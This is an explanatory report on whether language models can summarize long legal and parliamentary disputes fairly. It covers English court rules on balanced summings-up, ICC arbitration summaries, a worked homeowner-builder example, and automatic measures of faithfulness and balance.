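# Can language models fairly summarize long, contested disputes?

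## What a fair summary of a dispute has to do

A summary of a dispute condenses what the opposing parties have written or said for people who will not read the full text. Law clerks, parliamentary reporters and journalists have long written such summaries. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write some of them too, covering court filings, arbitration submissions, parliamentary debates and partisan news. Checking these summaries for errors is not enough, because a summary can favour one side even when every sentence in it is true.

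Most documents that people ask a model to summarize have one author, or several who agree. A summary of a sublease, for example, is mostly adequate if it gets the names, rent and dates right. The record of a dispute, meaning everything the parties submitted, has at least two authors who disagree, and each chose facts and words in order to win. Common-law courts rely on each side to argue its own case as hard as it can, and a neutral judge or jury then decides. The parties also answer each other's points, often in separate documents. One may write that the roof leaks, and the other may reply a hundred pages later that the leak comes from a skylight fitted by the first party's own roofer. A reader needs both statements to understand the dispute.

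In English civil cases, a defendant must respond to every allegation by admitting it, denying it or requiring the claimant to prove it. This rule is in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 16*, which governs the documents in which each side states its case. A defendant who denies an allegation must give reasons, and their own version of events if it differs from the claimant's. An allegation the defendant does not address generally counts as admitted, unless the defence sets out a case on that issue anyway or the allegation concerns the amount of money claimed. A claimant who does not reply to the defence is not taken to admit it, and the defendant must still prove what is in it. A lawyer used to these rules therefore has some reason to read an accusation as conceded if a summary presents it without a response, even when the defence rebuts it at length.

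English courts also have a format that keeps complaint and response together. The Ministry of Justice's *Scott Schedule note* describes a table for cases with several complaints of bad workmanship. Each row contains one complaint, the claimant's estimate of the repair cost, the defendant's response and the defendant's own estimate, and the last column is left blank for the judge. In the note's worked example, the claimant complains that a bath is not level and the water does not run out, and estimates the repair at £150. The defendant responds that the bath slopes slightly towards the plug, as it must, and estimates £25. Under the note, each cell should contain "the shortest possible summary", so a summary can evidently be both brief and balanced. The table also makes a missing response visible as an empty cell, while a prose paragraph would not mark the omission.

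Parliamentary debates have the same structure with more speakers. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support a proposal or one another. In its toy example, there are six arguments, and one proposal has more opposition than support. A summary with four arguments omits both direct attacks on that proposal, leaving net support. Another summary has only three arguments but is fairer, because the ones it includes preserve the net opposition.

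### How a language model condenses a record

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can work from at once, including the instruction, the documents and the summary as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, compares it to a working memory and gives its size in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 have a window of one million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages, so a million should hold roughly 2,500, enough for many disputes. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot.

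The instruction matters as much as the context window. Anthropic's *Legal summarization*, a guide for developers, states that "there is no single correct summary for any given document" and advises them to list the details they want. Its sample list for a sublease includes the parties, the property, the rent and the responsibilities for repairs. It doesn't cover who disputes what, since a sublease has no opposing side. Someone who adapts the list to a lawsuit has to decide whether "key points" means the claims, the answers or both. If the instruction doesn't specify, the summary will depend on the model's default tendencies. The guide's October 2025 version includes an unbiased and fair depiction of the legal arguments among its criteria for success, but that criterion doesn't specify what such a depiction requires.

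A summary also has to fit a length limit, which a user can set in the instruction or a developer can impose on the output. A 200-word summary of a 500-page record has less than half a word for each page. It has to leave out almost everything, and its fairness depends on which points it leaves out together.

A model can summarize the whole record in one step (flat summarization), or summarize each contribution separately and then combine those summaries (hierarchical summarization). *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) describes both methods for debates in the European Parliament. In its hierarchical method, the model first fills in a fixed template for each speech, with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments for it, any proposal, and two or three quotations. It then merges the templates into one summary. In a longer variant,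 after filling in the templates, the model writes separate summaries of all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals, and then combines the four.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe a similar but cruder method for texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Software cuts the document into chunks of fixed length. The model summarizes each chunk, then merges neighbouring summaries, level by level, until one remains. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, which are statements that the source does not support.

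How the record of a dispute is divided for summarizing matters a good deal. If the model condenses the claim and the defence separately, it shortens each accusation without access to the reply, and any reply it omits can't be recovered when the summaries are merged. Fixed-length chunks can separate an accusation from its reply just as easily. A flat summary avoids dividing the record but relies on the model to connect a sentence on page 10 with its rebuttal on page 300. Dividing the record by issue, as a Scott Schedule does, would keep accusations and replies together, though somebody has to match them first.

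Combining partial summaries can also distort a dispute. Anthropic's guide offers sample code that splits a text every 20,000 characters, then asks the model to combine the partial summaries "from different truthful sources" into a coherent whole. The premise that the sources are all truthful is reasonable for the chapters of a lease but false for a lawsuit, where the parties contradict each other. A model that accepts it may merge two rival accounts into one.

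### A homeowner, a builder and 200 words

In an invented example, a homeowner sues the builder of her kitchen extension and makes eight allegations. The builder answers six of them and adds a counterclaim against her, so the record contains eight points from her and seven from him.

| The homeowner alleges | The builder answers | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The new roof leaks | The leak comes from a skylight that her own roofer fitted | Allegation only |
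| The work finished nine weeks late | She changed the design twice | Allegation only |
| He did not come back to repair defects | He offered to, once she paid the overdue instalment | Allegation only |
| The kitchen floor slopes | The slope is within the tolerance in the contract | Allegation and answer |
| The wiring has no certificate | She hired a separate electrician for it | Neither |
| He overcharged for bricks | He charged the supplier's price | Neither |
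| His workers damaged the garden wall | No answer | Nothing |
| He left rubble in the drive | No answer | Nothing |
| (Counterclaim) | She owes him the overdue instalment of £9,000 | Nothing |

A model with a limit of 200 words spends most of them on the parties, the contract and the dates. The rest reads:

> The homeowner alleges that the new roof leaks, that the work finished nine weeks late and that the builder did not come back to repair defects. She also alleges that the kitchen floor slopes. The builder replies that the slope is within the contract's tolerance.

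Every sentence in this summary is true. Faithfulness is the degree to which the record supports a summary's statements, and Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, measure it as the share of the summary's points that are supported. This summary includes five points from the homeowner and the builder combined, and the record supports all five, so its faithfulness is perfect. If the model had added, without support, that the builder accepted blame for the roof, the score would fall to five out of six.

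Coverage is the share of a party's points in the record that the summary keeps. Ri and colleagues divide the number of key points in the summary by the number in the source, which gives the homeowner 4/8, or 50%, and the builder 1/7, or 14%. A reader would be more likely to notice, if anything, that the builder seems to have had no reply to the complaints about the roof, the delay and the repairs. All three are answered allegations, meaning accusations to which the other side replied somewhere in the record.

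Equal percentages would not have fixed this. Suppose the model had kept the same four allegations and, from the builder's side, the electrician, the price of the bricks and the counterclaim. Coverage would be nearly equal, at 50% against 43%, but all four allegations would appear without a reply. Coverage also gives the rubble in the drive the same weight as the leaking roof. It can help flag an unfair summary, but it is a poor definition of fairness. Whether the two sides deserve equal space is a further question, and courts and arbitrators have their own rules on it.

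The fault in the summary is omission, which means leaving out a point from the record that a reader needs to judge the dispute. Some omissions mislead more than others, and American securities law distinguishes two kinds. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about what companies must disclose to investors, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished a pure omission, where a speaker says nothing, from a half-truth, which is true as far as it goes but lacks a critical qualification. Justice Sonia Sotomayor used the example, which SCOTUSblog quotes, of a child who has eaten a whole cake. The child makes a pure omission if he says nothing about it to his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

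The sentence about the roof is misleading because it reports the complaint without the reply that qualifies it. The summary also leaves out the builder's counterclaim entirely. An omission matters more in a summary than it does elsewhere, because readers assume that a summary of a case covers the whole case. They will conclude that the builder is asking for nothing.

Misinformation researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a paper on detecting misleading news, describes articles that are accurate sentence by sentence but mislead by leaving out context about time, cause or quantity. The summary in the example omits such context, since it mentions the nine-week delay but not that the builder blames it on her changes to the design. A fact-checker who tested the summary one sentence at a time would pass it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking,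 attributes the problem to readers' inferences, which can go beyond what a logically sound claim supports.

A summary can include every point in a dispute and still favor one side through its wording. Framing is selection and wording that steer how a reader interprets the same facts. In *Framing*, an essay that sought a single definition of the term for the social sciences, Entman (1993) describes it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, for instance by placement or repetition. He adds that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes, so framing and omission overlap.

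The model could have written that the builder "refused" or "declined" to return. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best practice*, a note on how to report that a source had no comment, rejects "refused" because it implies that the source had a duty to speak and was dodging it. Nobody has a duty to talk to reporters, but a builder may well have a duty to repair his own defects, and the judge must decide, among other things, whether this builder had one while an instalment was overdue. "Refused" hints that he did, while the gentler "declined" may hint that he was free to say no. It is safest, though longer, to write that he did not return and that he says he offered to do so once she paid.

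Entman also distinguishes between including scattered opposing facts and challenging a dominant frame. The summary keeps only one of the builder's answers, about the slope of the floor, and that is a scattered fact. His main argument is that the homeowner kept changing her mind, hired other people whose work failed, and has not paid. The summary leaves all of this out, so it presents him as a bad builder who has a good answer to one complaint.

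Attribution means saying whose claim a statement is. Without the words "the homeowner alleges that", the summary would present the new roof's leaking as a fact before any court has found it so. A check against the record might not catch the change, because the homeowner's submission contains the sentence "the roof leaks". Attribution to the wrong party can also go undetected. Cunningham and colleagues point out that standard automatic scores can rate a summary highly even when it turns a speaker's opposition into support, because they compare overall content and do not track who said what.

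A fair summary also has to attribute statements with neutral verbs. Oxford University Press's *Verbs to avoid for attribution*, a guide for student reporters, recommends "said", warning that "claimed" casts doubt on a remark and that "admitted" implies a concession or a confession. A summary in which the homeowner "states" and the builder "claims" is slanted toward the homeowner. "Admitted" is worse in an English civil case, where an admission is a formal step that means the claimant no longer has to prove the point.

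The summary could instead have used its five points for the roof and the skylight, the delay and the changes of design, and the counterclaim. It would then cover 2 of the homeowner's 8 points and 3 of the builder's 7, and include the reply to each accusation. The homeowner could fairly object that it leaves out her complaint about the repairs. Any short summary will give someone an objection like that, but readers of this one would at least know what the two disagree about.

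Several kinds of evidence help show whether language models write the better version or the worse one. Legal practice shows what courts and arbitrators expect of a neutral summary. Research on measurement shows how far balance can be quantified. In controlled experiments, researchers give models records with known contents and examine the output. Documented cases show what happens when courts, arbitrators and news services rely on that output. Most of the published experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, so their findings may not carry over to current models.

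## Rules for neutral summaries in courts and arbitration

At the end of a jury trial in England and Wales, the judge explains the law to the jurors and summarizes the evidence. Lawyers call this the summing-up. The judge must stay neutral while condensing a disputed record for the people who will decide between the two sides. If the jury convicts and the summing-up was unfair enough to the defendant, the Court of Appeal can quash the conviction. Its judges have therefore had to explain what makes a summary unfair, sometimes by going through a transcript passage by passage.

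Convicted defendants bring these appeals, so the rulings concern summaries that allegedly favoured the prosecution. The principle applies to both sides, but the law reports contain few examples of summaries that favoured the defence too much.

### What a judge must put to the jury

In *R v Aaron Hewson* (2023), the Court of Appeal quoted the rule that the judge must summarize the evidence on the issues the jury has to decide, "to such extent as is necessary". The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2020), a handbook for judges, reproduces more detailed advice from a review of efficiency in the criminal courts. The judge should remind the jury of the main issues and, except in the simplest cases, of the nature of the evidence on each. The reminder should include a balanced account of the issues the defence has raised, but it need not recount all the relevant evidence, so a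 judge who leaves out half of each side's points may still be doing the job properly.

A judge must sum up even an improbable defence, because a fair hearing is an absolute principle of an English trial, according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's digest of *R v Marr* (1989). *Regina v Silverman* (1987) is close to the homeowner's dispute with her builder. The prosecution said that Silverman had grossly overcharged two sisters for work on their home. The trial judge did not identify his defence for the jury, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

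Judges must summarize the evidence fairly even in short trials. 25 Bedford Row, a London barristers' chambers, describes *Ravinskiy* (2021) as another reminder that a "short and simple" case still needs a fair and balanced summary of the evidence. *NCL v R*, a commentary from the legal database CaseMine, describes a short trial that depended on whom the jury believed. The judge did not summarize the defence case, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Pointing the jurors to the transcript of the defendant's police interview among their papers was not enough. By the same reasoning, software that summarizes one side's case in prose but only links to the other side's would be unfair.

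A judge's duty to present the defence case has limits. Under *Regina v Hillier and Farrar* (1993), if a defendant chooses not to give evidence, the judge must briefly remind the jury of what he said before the trial and of any help that prosecution witnesses gave him, but has no duty to build up a defence for him. A judge also shouldn't keep repeating witnesses' denials from cross-examination, which can make a summing-up unfair and distorted, according to LCCSA's *R v Terence Reeves* (1998). If a summary follows each of forty accusations with "which he denies", every accusation has a response, but the reader learns almost nothing about the defence.

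Judges also warn jurors about the summary itself. *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024) advises judges to tell jurors that they alone decide which evidence is important, whether or not the judge mentions it. This is sound advice for readers of any summary, but it does not excuse a bad one. In *Regina v Gilbey* (1990), Lord Justice Lloyd said that a judge cannot save a "fundamentally unbalanced" summing-up by repeating that the matter is for the jury. A notice under an AI summary telling readers to check the original is a similar warning, and it probably can't make up for an unbalanced summary either.

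The best-known account of what balance means comes from *Regina v Nelson* (1996). Lord Justice Simon Brown said that every defendant has the right to have his defence put to the jury faithfully and accurately, but is not entitled to have it put "blandly and uncritically". If the defence is full of inconsistencies, the judge may point them out. In the same passage, which the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *R v Marchant* (2018), he asks the judge to give "full and fair weight to the evidence and arguments of each side", but adds that the judge need not "top up the case for one side" to correct an imbalance. On this view, a summary that makes a weak case look weak can still be impartial.

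### Why one appeal succeeded and another failed

In *Hewson*, a jury convicted a man of sexual offences against three women who were friends and worked together. He denied the offences, saying that one of the women had consented and that all three had colluded in their accusations. The trial judge's summary was fairly full. The judge recounted the women's recorded interviews in some detail and their cross-examination more briefly, and covered both the defendant's police interview and his evidence in court. On appeal, nobody criticized the summary's structure or the written directions on the law. The summary might well have received a good score on a measure of coverage.

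The judge erred in what he added and in a few things he left out. He told the jurors that they might think collusion "a very odd story", because friends who wanted to get a man into trouble could simply have accused him of rape. The prosecution had never argued this. The Court of Appeal thought it a bad argument, at least about the woman whose evidence the judge was discussing, because the defence said she was describing real events and lying only about consent. The judge also asked why another of the women would call the defendant "supportive" if she was making up her allegations, but he did not mention that she had resumed a sexual relationship with the defendant after learning of her friends' accusations, which the defence relied on as a sign of collusion.

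One passage looked balanced because it gave both sides' positions, and it would have passed a test that checks only for that. The judge gave the defence's position as "Concoction, conspiracy, fabrication, make up", and the prosecution's as a short, reasonable speech about how people naturally confide in their friends. The Court of Appeal attached little weight to this passage alone, but read it together with the others.

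The most serious omission concerned an account that one woman had signed for the police, which differed in three respects from the interview she recorded soon afterwards. The judge did not mention two of the differences. He repeated her words on the third, but did not tell the jury that the defence had put them to her as an inconsistency.

The court said that a judge would not necessarily have had to comment on these inconsistencies in an otherwise balanced summing-up. It objected because nearly all the judge's comments went against the defence, in what it called a "drip, drip, drip". Jurors who heard this might think that the judge had left out a defence point because it was unimportant. The usual warning that the jurors decide the facts did not cure this, and the court quashed every conviction under appeal. It also advised judges to avoid the phrase "you may think", which a jury can hear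 as "I, the judge, think", and to attribute prosecution arguments to the prosecution, since failing to do so had helped to overturn a verdict.

The defendant in *Marchant* made a similar-sounding complaint and lost. A jury had convicted him of rape at a trial where the only real issue was consent. His barrister called the summing-up "death by a thousand cuts". The judge had not explained how the complainant's first accounts to other people differed from her police interview. He had reminded the jury of her bruises but not of the defence's point that they were not where she said the defendant had gripped her. While going through the defendant's police interview, he had also invited the jurors to write headings such as "bruises" in the margin where the answers were open to attack.

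The Court of Appeal accepted much of this. It agreed that the judge had downplayed or omitted a number of defence arguments and called one passage "a somewhat unfair portrayal" of the evidence. But it dismissed the appeal because it found that the real imbalance was between the prosecution and defence cases. The complainant had texted the defendant the day before to say that she did not want a relationship with him. He left the flat in a hurry afterwards, while she ran upstairs in great distress and said that he had raped her. In court he added details he had not given before. The judge had also told the jury that the defendant was under huge pressure in his interview, and had ended with a full summary of his evidence.

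Counting omissions would not distinguish these two cases. In *Hewson*, the judge added his own arguments against the defence and left out material that contradicted an important witness. In *Marchant*, the judge's comments mostly followed the evidence, and the court thought that none of the missing arguments had enough substance to need repeating. The court had to assess the quality of the arguments to reach that conclusion. The standard is still in use. CaseMine reports that the court relied on *Marchant* in *Peppiatt* (2025) when it upheld a judge's emphasis on an eyewitness.

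The Court of Appeal is fairly relaxed about how a judge arranges a summing-up. In *R v Shirley* (2013), the defence complained that the judge had never gathered the points against the complainant's reliability in one place. He had mentioned substantially all of them, but they were scattered through his review of the evidence. The court said that other judges might have summarized the defence much more fully, but it still found the summing-up fair and balanced as a whole. This is in tension with Entman's point that scattered opposing facts do little to challenge a dominant frame.

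This is probably because the jurors had already heard the defence case from the defence. In *Shirley*, the defence barrister had made her closing speech the afternoon before, and the summing-up took little more than a morning. In *Marchant*, the court noted that the jury had just heard the arguments the judge left out. Someone who reads a summary instead of the record has heard neither side. If the summary omits the builder's reply about the skylight, that reader has no other source for it, so a written summary that replaces the record should meet a stricter standard than the courts applied in these appeals.

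The test on appeal is also lenient, so a mediocre summary can pass it. In *Marchant*, the court asked whether there was a real risk that the problems had "materially impeded" the jury from considering both cases fairly.

English judges have not fully settled how far a neutral summary may evaluate the evidence. In *Nelson*, Simon Brown saw no reason why a judge should withhold "his own powers of logic and analysis" from the jury. In *Haddon* (2020), quoted in *Hewson*, the judges found it hard to imagine when it would help a jury to learn the trial judge's personal views. Later rulings allow a judge to point out what supports or undermines each side, and even to express a view, but only with great care. The distinction between analysis and opinion matters for AI summaries because a reader can mistake a model's opinion of the evidence for part of the record.

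### Which summaries the parties can correct

Appeals can correct a summary, but they are slow and expensive. Courts and arbitrators also have cheaper methods, which differ mainly in whether the parties see the summary before anyone relies on it.

| Document | Who writes it | How the parties can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's directions on the law | The judge | The advocates see or discuss a draft before the jury hears it |
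| Judge's summary of the evidence | The judge | The advocates can object once they have heard it, or appeal |
| ICC Terms of Reference | The arbitrators | The parties comment and sign |
| Agreed statement of facts | The parties | Nothing goes in unless both sides accept it |
| Joint list of issues | The parties | Each side can propose changes |
| Bench memo | A law clerk | Usually not at all, because they do not see it |

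Maddison and colleagues say in their handbook that a judge should give the advocates a draft of the legal directions, or at least discuss the directions with them in detail beforehand. The same applies to the "route to verdict", a written list of questions that leads the jurors to their decision. The list must include every element of the offence that is open to dispute, and they cite a case in which the Court of Appeal overturned a conviction because the list left one out. An advocate who sees a draft can spot such an omission before it does any harm.

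The summary of the evidence gets less scrutiny in advance. In *Hewson*, the judge asked the lawyers after he had finished whether they had any comments on it, and neither did. The Court of Appeal did not hold this against the defence barrister, saying that it is hard to ask for a correction when the complaint concerns the overall effect of many comments. In *Marchant*, by contrast, it said that the lawyers should have pointed out any material inaccuracies at the time. A chance to object evidently works much better for fixing a wrong date or a missing reply than for fixing a slant that runs through the whole text.

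Another approach is to let each side summarize its own case. The barrister Marie Spenwyn explains in *Defence Statements and openings* that the defence in an English trial could traditionally give an opening address only at the start of its own case, and only if it was calling evidence other than the defendant's own. The prosecution could therefore dominate the presentation of the issues in a long trial. Judges now ask the defence for a short summary of the issues at the start of the trial. A party's summary of its own case will be partisan, but it is unlikely to omit the party's best point.

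Arbitration, in which parties pay private arbitrators to decide their dispute instead of a court, used to have a more formal document called the Terms of Reference. The 2021 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers arbitrations between businesses around the world, required arbitrators to draw it up early in the case. It summarized each party's claims and what each party wanted, with the amounts of money where known, and listed the issues to be decided unless the arbitrators thought a list inappropriate. The arbitrators and the parties then signed it.

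The signature made the summary unusual because a party could refuse to sign if it found its case misdescribed. Paoletti (2019) notes in *Summaries and Issues in the ICC Terms of Reference* that one party cannot hold up the case by refusing, because the arbitrators write the document and the ICC can approve it without that party's signature. Under the model form that the ICC published in 2018, if a party does not sign, arbitrators are to adapt or remove any provision that records an additional agreement between the parties, so that the document does not present one side's wishes as agreed.

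The ICC has since dropped the requirement in new rules that came into force on 1 June 2026, which it presents as an effort to make arbitration clearer and more efficient (ICC, 2026). According to the law firm King & Spalding's *The ICC Introduces Its 2026 Arbitration Rules*, courts could use the Terms to judge whether arbitrators had decided matters that the parties never put to them. Courts will now have to look at the parties' written submissions and the arbitrators' procedural orders instead. Arbitrations that began before June 2026 generally stay under the older rules, because the 2021 text ties each case to the rules in effect on the day it started (ICC comparison of the two versions, 2026).

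Summaries that the parties approve can still be useful, although arbitrators can evidently manage without a signed one, at least when they read the submissions themselves. The ICC's faster procedure for smaller claims never required Terms of Reference, and the ICC counts more than 1,000 such cases since 2017, with almost 600 awards. King & Spalding add that, where such a summary is useful, arbitrators have put similar material into procedural orders that the parties agree and sign. The signature matters more when the decision-maker may not read the full record, which is why some AI arbitration systems ask the parties to confirm a summary first.

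An agreed statement of facts goes further, since both sides must accept every sentence. In an English trial, the judge tells the jury that agreed facts are not in dispute. But such a statement tends to leave out what the parties are fighting about, and it does not settle what the facts imply. In *Marchant*, the two sides agreed where the doctor had found bruises and that the medical findings neither confirmed nor refuted the allegation. The judge then told the jury that it could treat the findings as support for the allegation, and the defence appealed partly over that remark. A joint list of issues instead records what the parties disagree about. This makes it a useful checklist for a summary, but it does not include either side's evidence.

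The law clerk's bench memo is the closest human equivalent to an AI summary for a judge. In American appeal courts, a clerk, often a recent law graduate, reads the parties' written arguments and condenses them for the judge before the hearing. The memo sets out the facts and the issues, and often recommends a result. The parties do not normally see it, so they cannot correct mistakes in it directly, though they may guess at its contents from the judge's questions and respond to those. The main protection is that the judge also has the parties' written arguments, but how much this helps depends on how much time the judge spends on them.

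### Equal space, a share of the record, or the weight of the evidence

None of these procedures specifies how much of a summary each side should get. The simplest standard is equal space, which anyone can check by counting words, without deciding who is right. In the 200-word summary of the building dispute, the homeowner's allegations take up 34 words and the builder's only reply takes up 11.

Giving both sides equal space doesn't work for the allegations about the damaged garden wall and the rubble in the drive, because the builder answered neither. To give him as many words as the homeowner on these points, a summary would have to include something irrelevant or invented. *Hillier and Farrar* suggests a better approach, which is to say that he gave no answer and move on. In an English civil case, that silence may well count as an admission, so a reader needs to know about it.

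The main objection to equal space comes from writing about journalism, where critics call the problem false balance. Giving a well-supported position and a poorly supported one the same room in a news story suggests that the evidence is evenly divided. In the standard example, news stories for years set climate scientists beside people who denied that human activity was warming the planet, though nearly all researchers in the field agreed that it was. Such a story could mislead readers even if every quotation was accurate. A summary could do the same to the homeowner. If three independent surveyors traced the leak to the builder's work, and the builder had only his word that the skylight was to blame, giving each account fifty words would make the two seem equally well supported.

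One reply, from *Nelson*, is that a summary can be impartial even when the two sides are unevenly matched. A summarizer can therefore report that three surveyors support one side and none support the other. The summary must still include the builder's explanation, because *Marr* protects even an improbable defence, but it need not make that explanation look stronger than it is.

The objection that equal space creates false balance is weaker for a live dispute than for science reporting. A reporter who covers the climate can rely on decades of published research. Someone who summarizes a lawsuit before trial may have only two accounts and a pile of documents, with no witnesses cross-examined yet. It is the judge's job to decide that one side's case is poor. If the summarizer has no good way to assess the evidence, giving each side roughly equal space on each contested issue is a defensible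 fallback, as long as the summary doesn't supply replies to allegations that a party left unanswered.

A different standard gives each side space in proportion to its share of the record. The homeowner has eight points and the builder seven, so out of 100 words she would get 53 and he would get 47. The split depends on how the points are counted. If she divides the leaking roof into a leak, a damp wall, a stained ceiling and a ruined lamp, she has eleven points and gets 61 words. Counting pages is worse, because it penalizes brevity and favors a party who can afford more lawyers. If she files 400 pages, mostly photographs and emails, and he files 100, she gets 80 words and he gets 20.

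Allocating space in proportion to how much each side said makes more sense when summarizing a parliamentary debate than a lawsuit. If forty members speak against a proposal and five speak for it, readers want to know those numbers. The length of a legal filing is weak evidence of whether its claims are true.

The standard closest to English practice is weight according to the evidence. Under it, the roof, the delay and the unpaid instalment would probably take up most of the builder's summary, and the price of the bricks might get a clause or nothing. The danger is that the summarizer starts to decide the case, as the judge in *Hewson* appeared to do. One safeguard is to report the evidence, say whose it is, and leave out any opinion of it. Suppose that both sides had instructed the same surveyor:

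> The homeowner says the new roof leaks. The builder says the water comes through a skylight her own roofer fitted. The surveyor both sides hired found water entering at the skylight.

This summary favours the builder because the evidence does. It doesn't use the phrase "you may think", and the homeowner could check any sentence against the record and challenge it.

It is harder to decide which issues deserve those words, because that depends on a view of what matters. The amount of money at stake is a rough guide that doesn't require deciding who is right. The ICC's old summary included the amounts claimed, and a Scott Schedule gives a repair estimate for each complaint. By that measure, the builder's £9,000 counterclaim should come well before the rubble in the drive. But the parties choose their own figures, so a homeowner who knew that the summary ranked issues by the amount claimed would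 have a reason to ask for more.

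## How faithfulness and balance are measured

An appeal court can judge a summary by reading it beside the transcript, but this is too slow for researchers who compare language models on thousands of summaries, so they use automatic scores. Developers designed many of these scores for news summaries, where the main aim was to resemble the original. The scores differ considerably in which faults they can detect in a summary of a dispute.

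### Matching words, meanings and claims

ROUGE, a family of scores introduced in 2004 and still widely used, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text. The reference is usually a summary written by a person, but it can also be the record itself. ROUGE-2, for instance, counts pairs of adjacent words. Its recall is the share of the reference's pairs that also occur in the summary, and its precision is the share of the summary's pairs that also occur in the reference.

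Suppose the reference text is "The builder says the leak comes from the skylight", which contains eight pairs of adjacent words. The sentence "The homeowner says the leak comes from the skylight" shares six of them and scores 75%, although it attributes the builder's defence to his opponent. "According to him, water enters through a rooflight" is accurate but scores zero because it shares none of the pairs.

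BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of looking for exact matches. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning in context, so "skylight" and "rooflight" get similar embeddings. BERTScore then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. Precision is the average similarity over the words of the summary, so it falls when the summary contains material that the source lacks. Recall is the average over the words of the source, so it falls when the summary leaves material out. The usual BERTScore combines the two. It tolerates paraphrase better than ROUGE, but opposites such as "support" and "oppose" often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts.

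An entailment check uses a model trained to estimate whether one passage implies another. To test faithfulness, it compares each sentence of the summary with the source. If the summary says that the builder never offered to return, but the source says that he did, a good check will reject the sentence even though most of its words match.

But an entailment check of this kind tests only the claims in the summary, so it can't detect when the summary leaves out a party's reply. If it accepts support from any passage in the record, it will also pass a summary that states one party's allegation as fact.

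### Three speakers and some doughnuts

In their study of the European Parliament, Cunningham and colleagues show that scoring a text as a whole can handle disagreement badly. They scored four summaries of a toy debate in which John supports a proposal to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste, and Ringo would spend the money on pastries. One of the summaries swaps John's and Paul's opinions.

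| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The summary that reverses two people's positions gets a whole-text BERTScore of 0.72, while the accurate paraphrase gets 0.62. ROUGE-2 penalizes the paraphrase far more heavily. Choosing a summarizer by either score would therefore favor one that misreports the debate in familiar words over one that paraphrases it accurately.

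The last column shows the fix Cunningham and colleagues propose. They give the finished summary to a second language model, which reconstructs each speaker's contribution from the summary alone. They then calculate BERTScore between each reconstruction and what that speaker said, and average the results. If the summary wrongly says John opposed the doughnuts, his reconstruction will too, and it will match his speech poorly. The paraphrase now correctly scores higher than the reversal, 0.56 to 0.50. But the gap is small, and the paraphrase still scores far below the faithful summary, so the method continues to reward a speaker's own wording.

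The reconstruction could itself introduce errors. Cunningham and colleagues used the open model Qwen3 for this step and did not use it to write summaries. Three human experts checked its reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. The researchers also had four models reconstruct the same 147 speeches, and the scores correlated at 0.74 or higher for every pair of models. The main study applied the method to summaries by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

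Splitting the score into precision and recall separates two kinds of unfairness. Low recall for one party's members means the summaries leave out much of what they said, while low precision means the summaries attribute things to them that they did not say. If a summary never mentions a speaker, standard software would give that speaker zero for both, but Cunningham and colleagues set the precision to 1 because the summary attributes nothing false to them. However, this means a summarizer can get perfect precision for a speaker by ignoring them.

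### Each side's share of the summary

Other measures compare how much of the summary each group of people gets. One of these, proportional representation, applies the share-of-the-record standard, under which each group should get the same share of the summary as it has of the input.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, turned this idea into four metrics. They measure shares in tokens. Each group's share of the source is easy to count because the data record who wrote what. The summary is in new words, so they estimate each group's share of it by matching single words, by using BERTScore, and by using BARTScore, which uses another language model to estimate how well the summary follows from each group's text. The default target is each group's share of the source, which they call ratio fairness, but a user can choose equal shares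 or any other split.

In the 200-word summary of the building dispute, the homeowner's allegations took up 34 words and the builder's reply 11, a split of 76% to 24%. Suppose the homeowner wrote 60% of the record and the builder wrote 40%. In the formulas below, p is a group's share of the record, q is its share of the summary, r is the number of groups, and s is a group's shortfall, which is p − q, or zero if q is greater than p.

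| Metric | Formula | Result for the building dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) | 1 if q < τ × p for any group, otherwise 0 | 1 (unfair), since 24% is below 0.8 × 40% |
| Unfair Error Rate (UER) | sum of s over all groups ÷ r | 8 points, the average of 0 and 16 |
| Area Under Curve (AUC) | average of BUR as τ runs from 0 to 1 | 0.4, since the summary fails once τ exceeds 0.6 |
| Second-Order Fairness (SOF) | average distance of each s from the mean of s | 8 points |

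The tolerance τ (tau) sets how far a group can fall below its share before the summary counts as unfair. Zhang and colleagues use 0.8, citing a guide to employment testing. AUC does not require choosing a value for τ. For a single summary with two sides, SOF always equals UER, so it is useful only when the shortfalls are averaged over many summaries. SOF is then close to zero if builders fall short as often as homeowners do, and higher if the same side keeps falling short.

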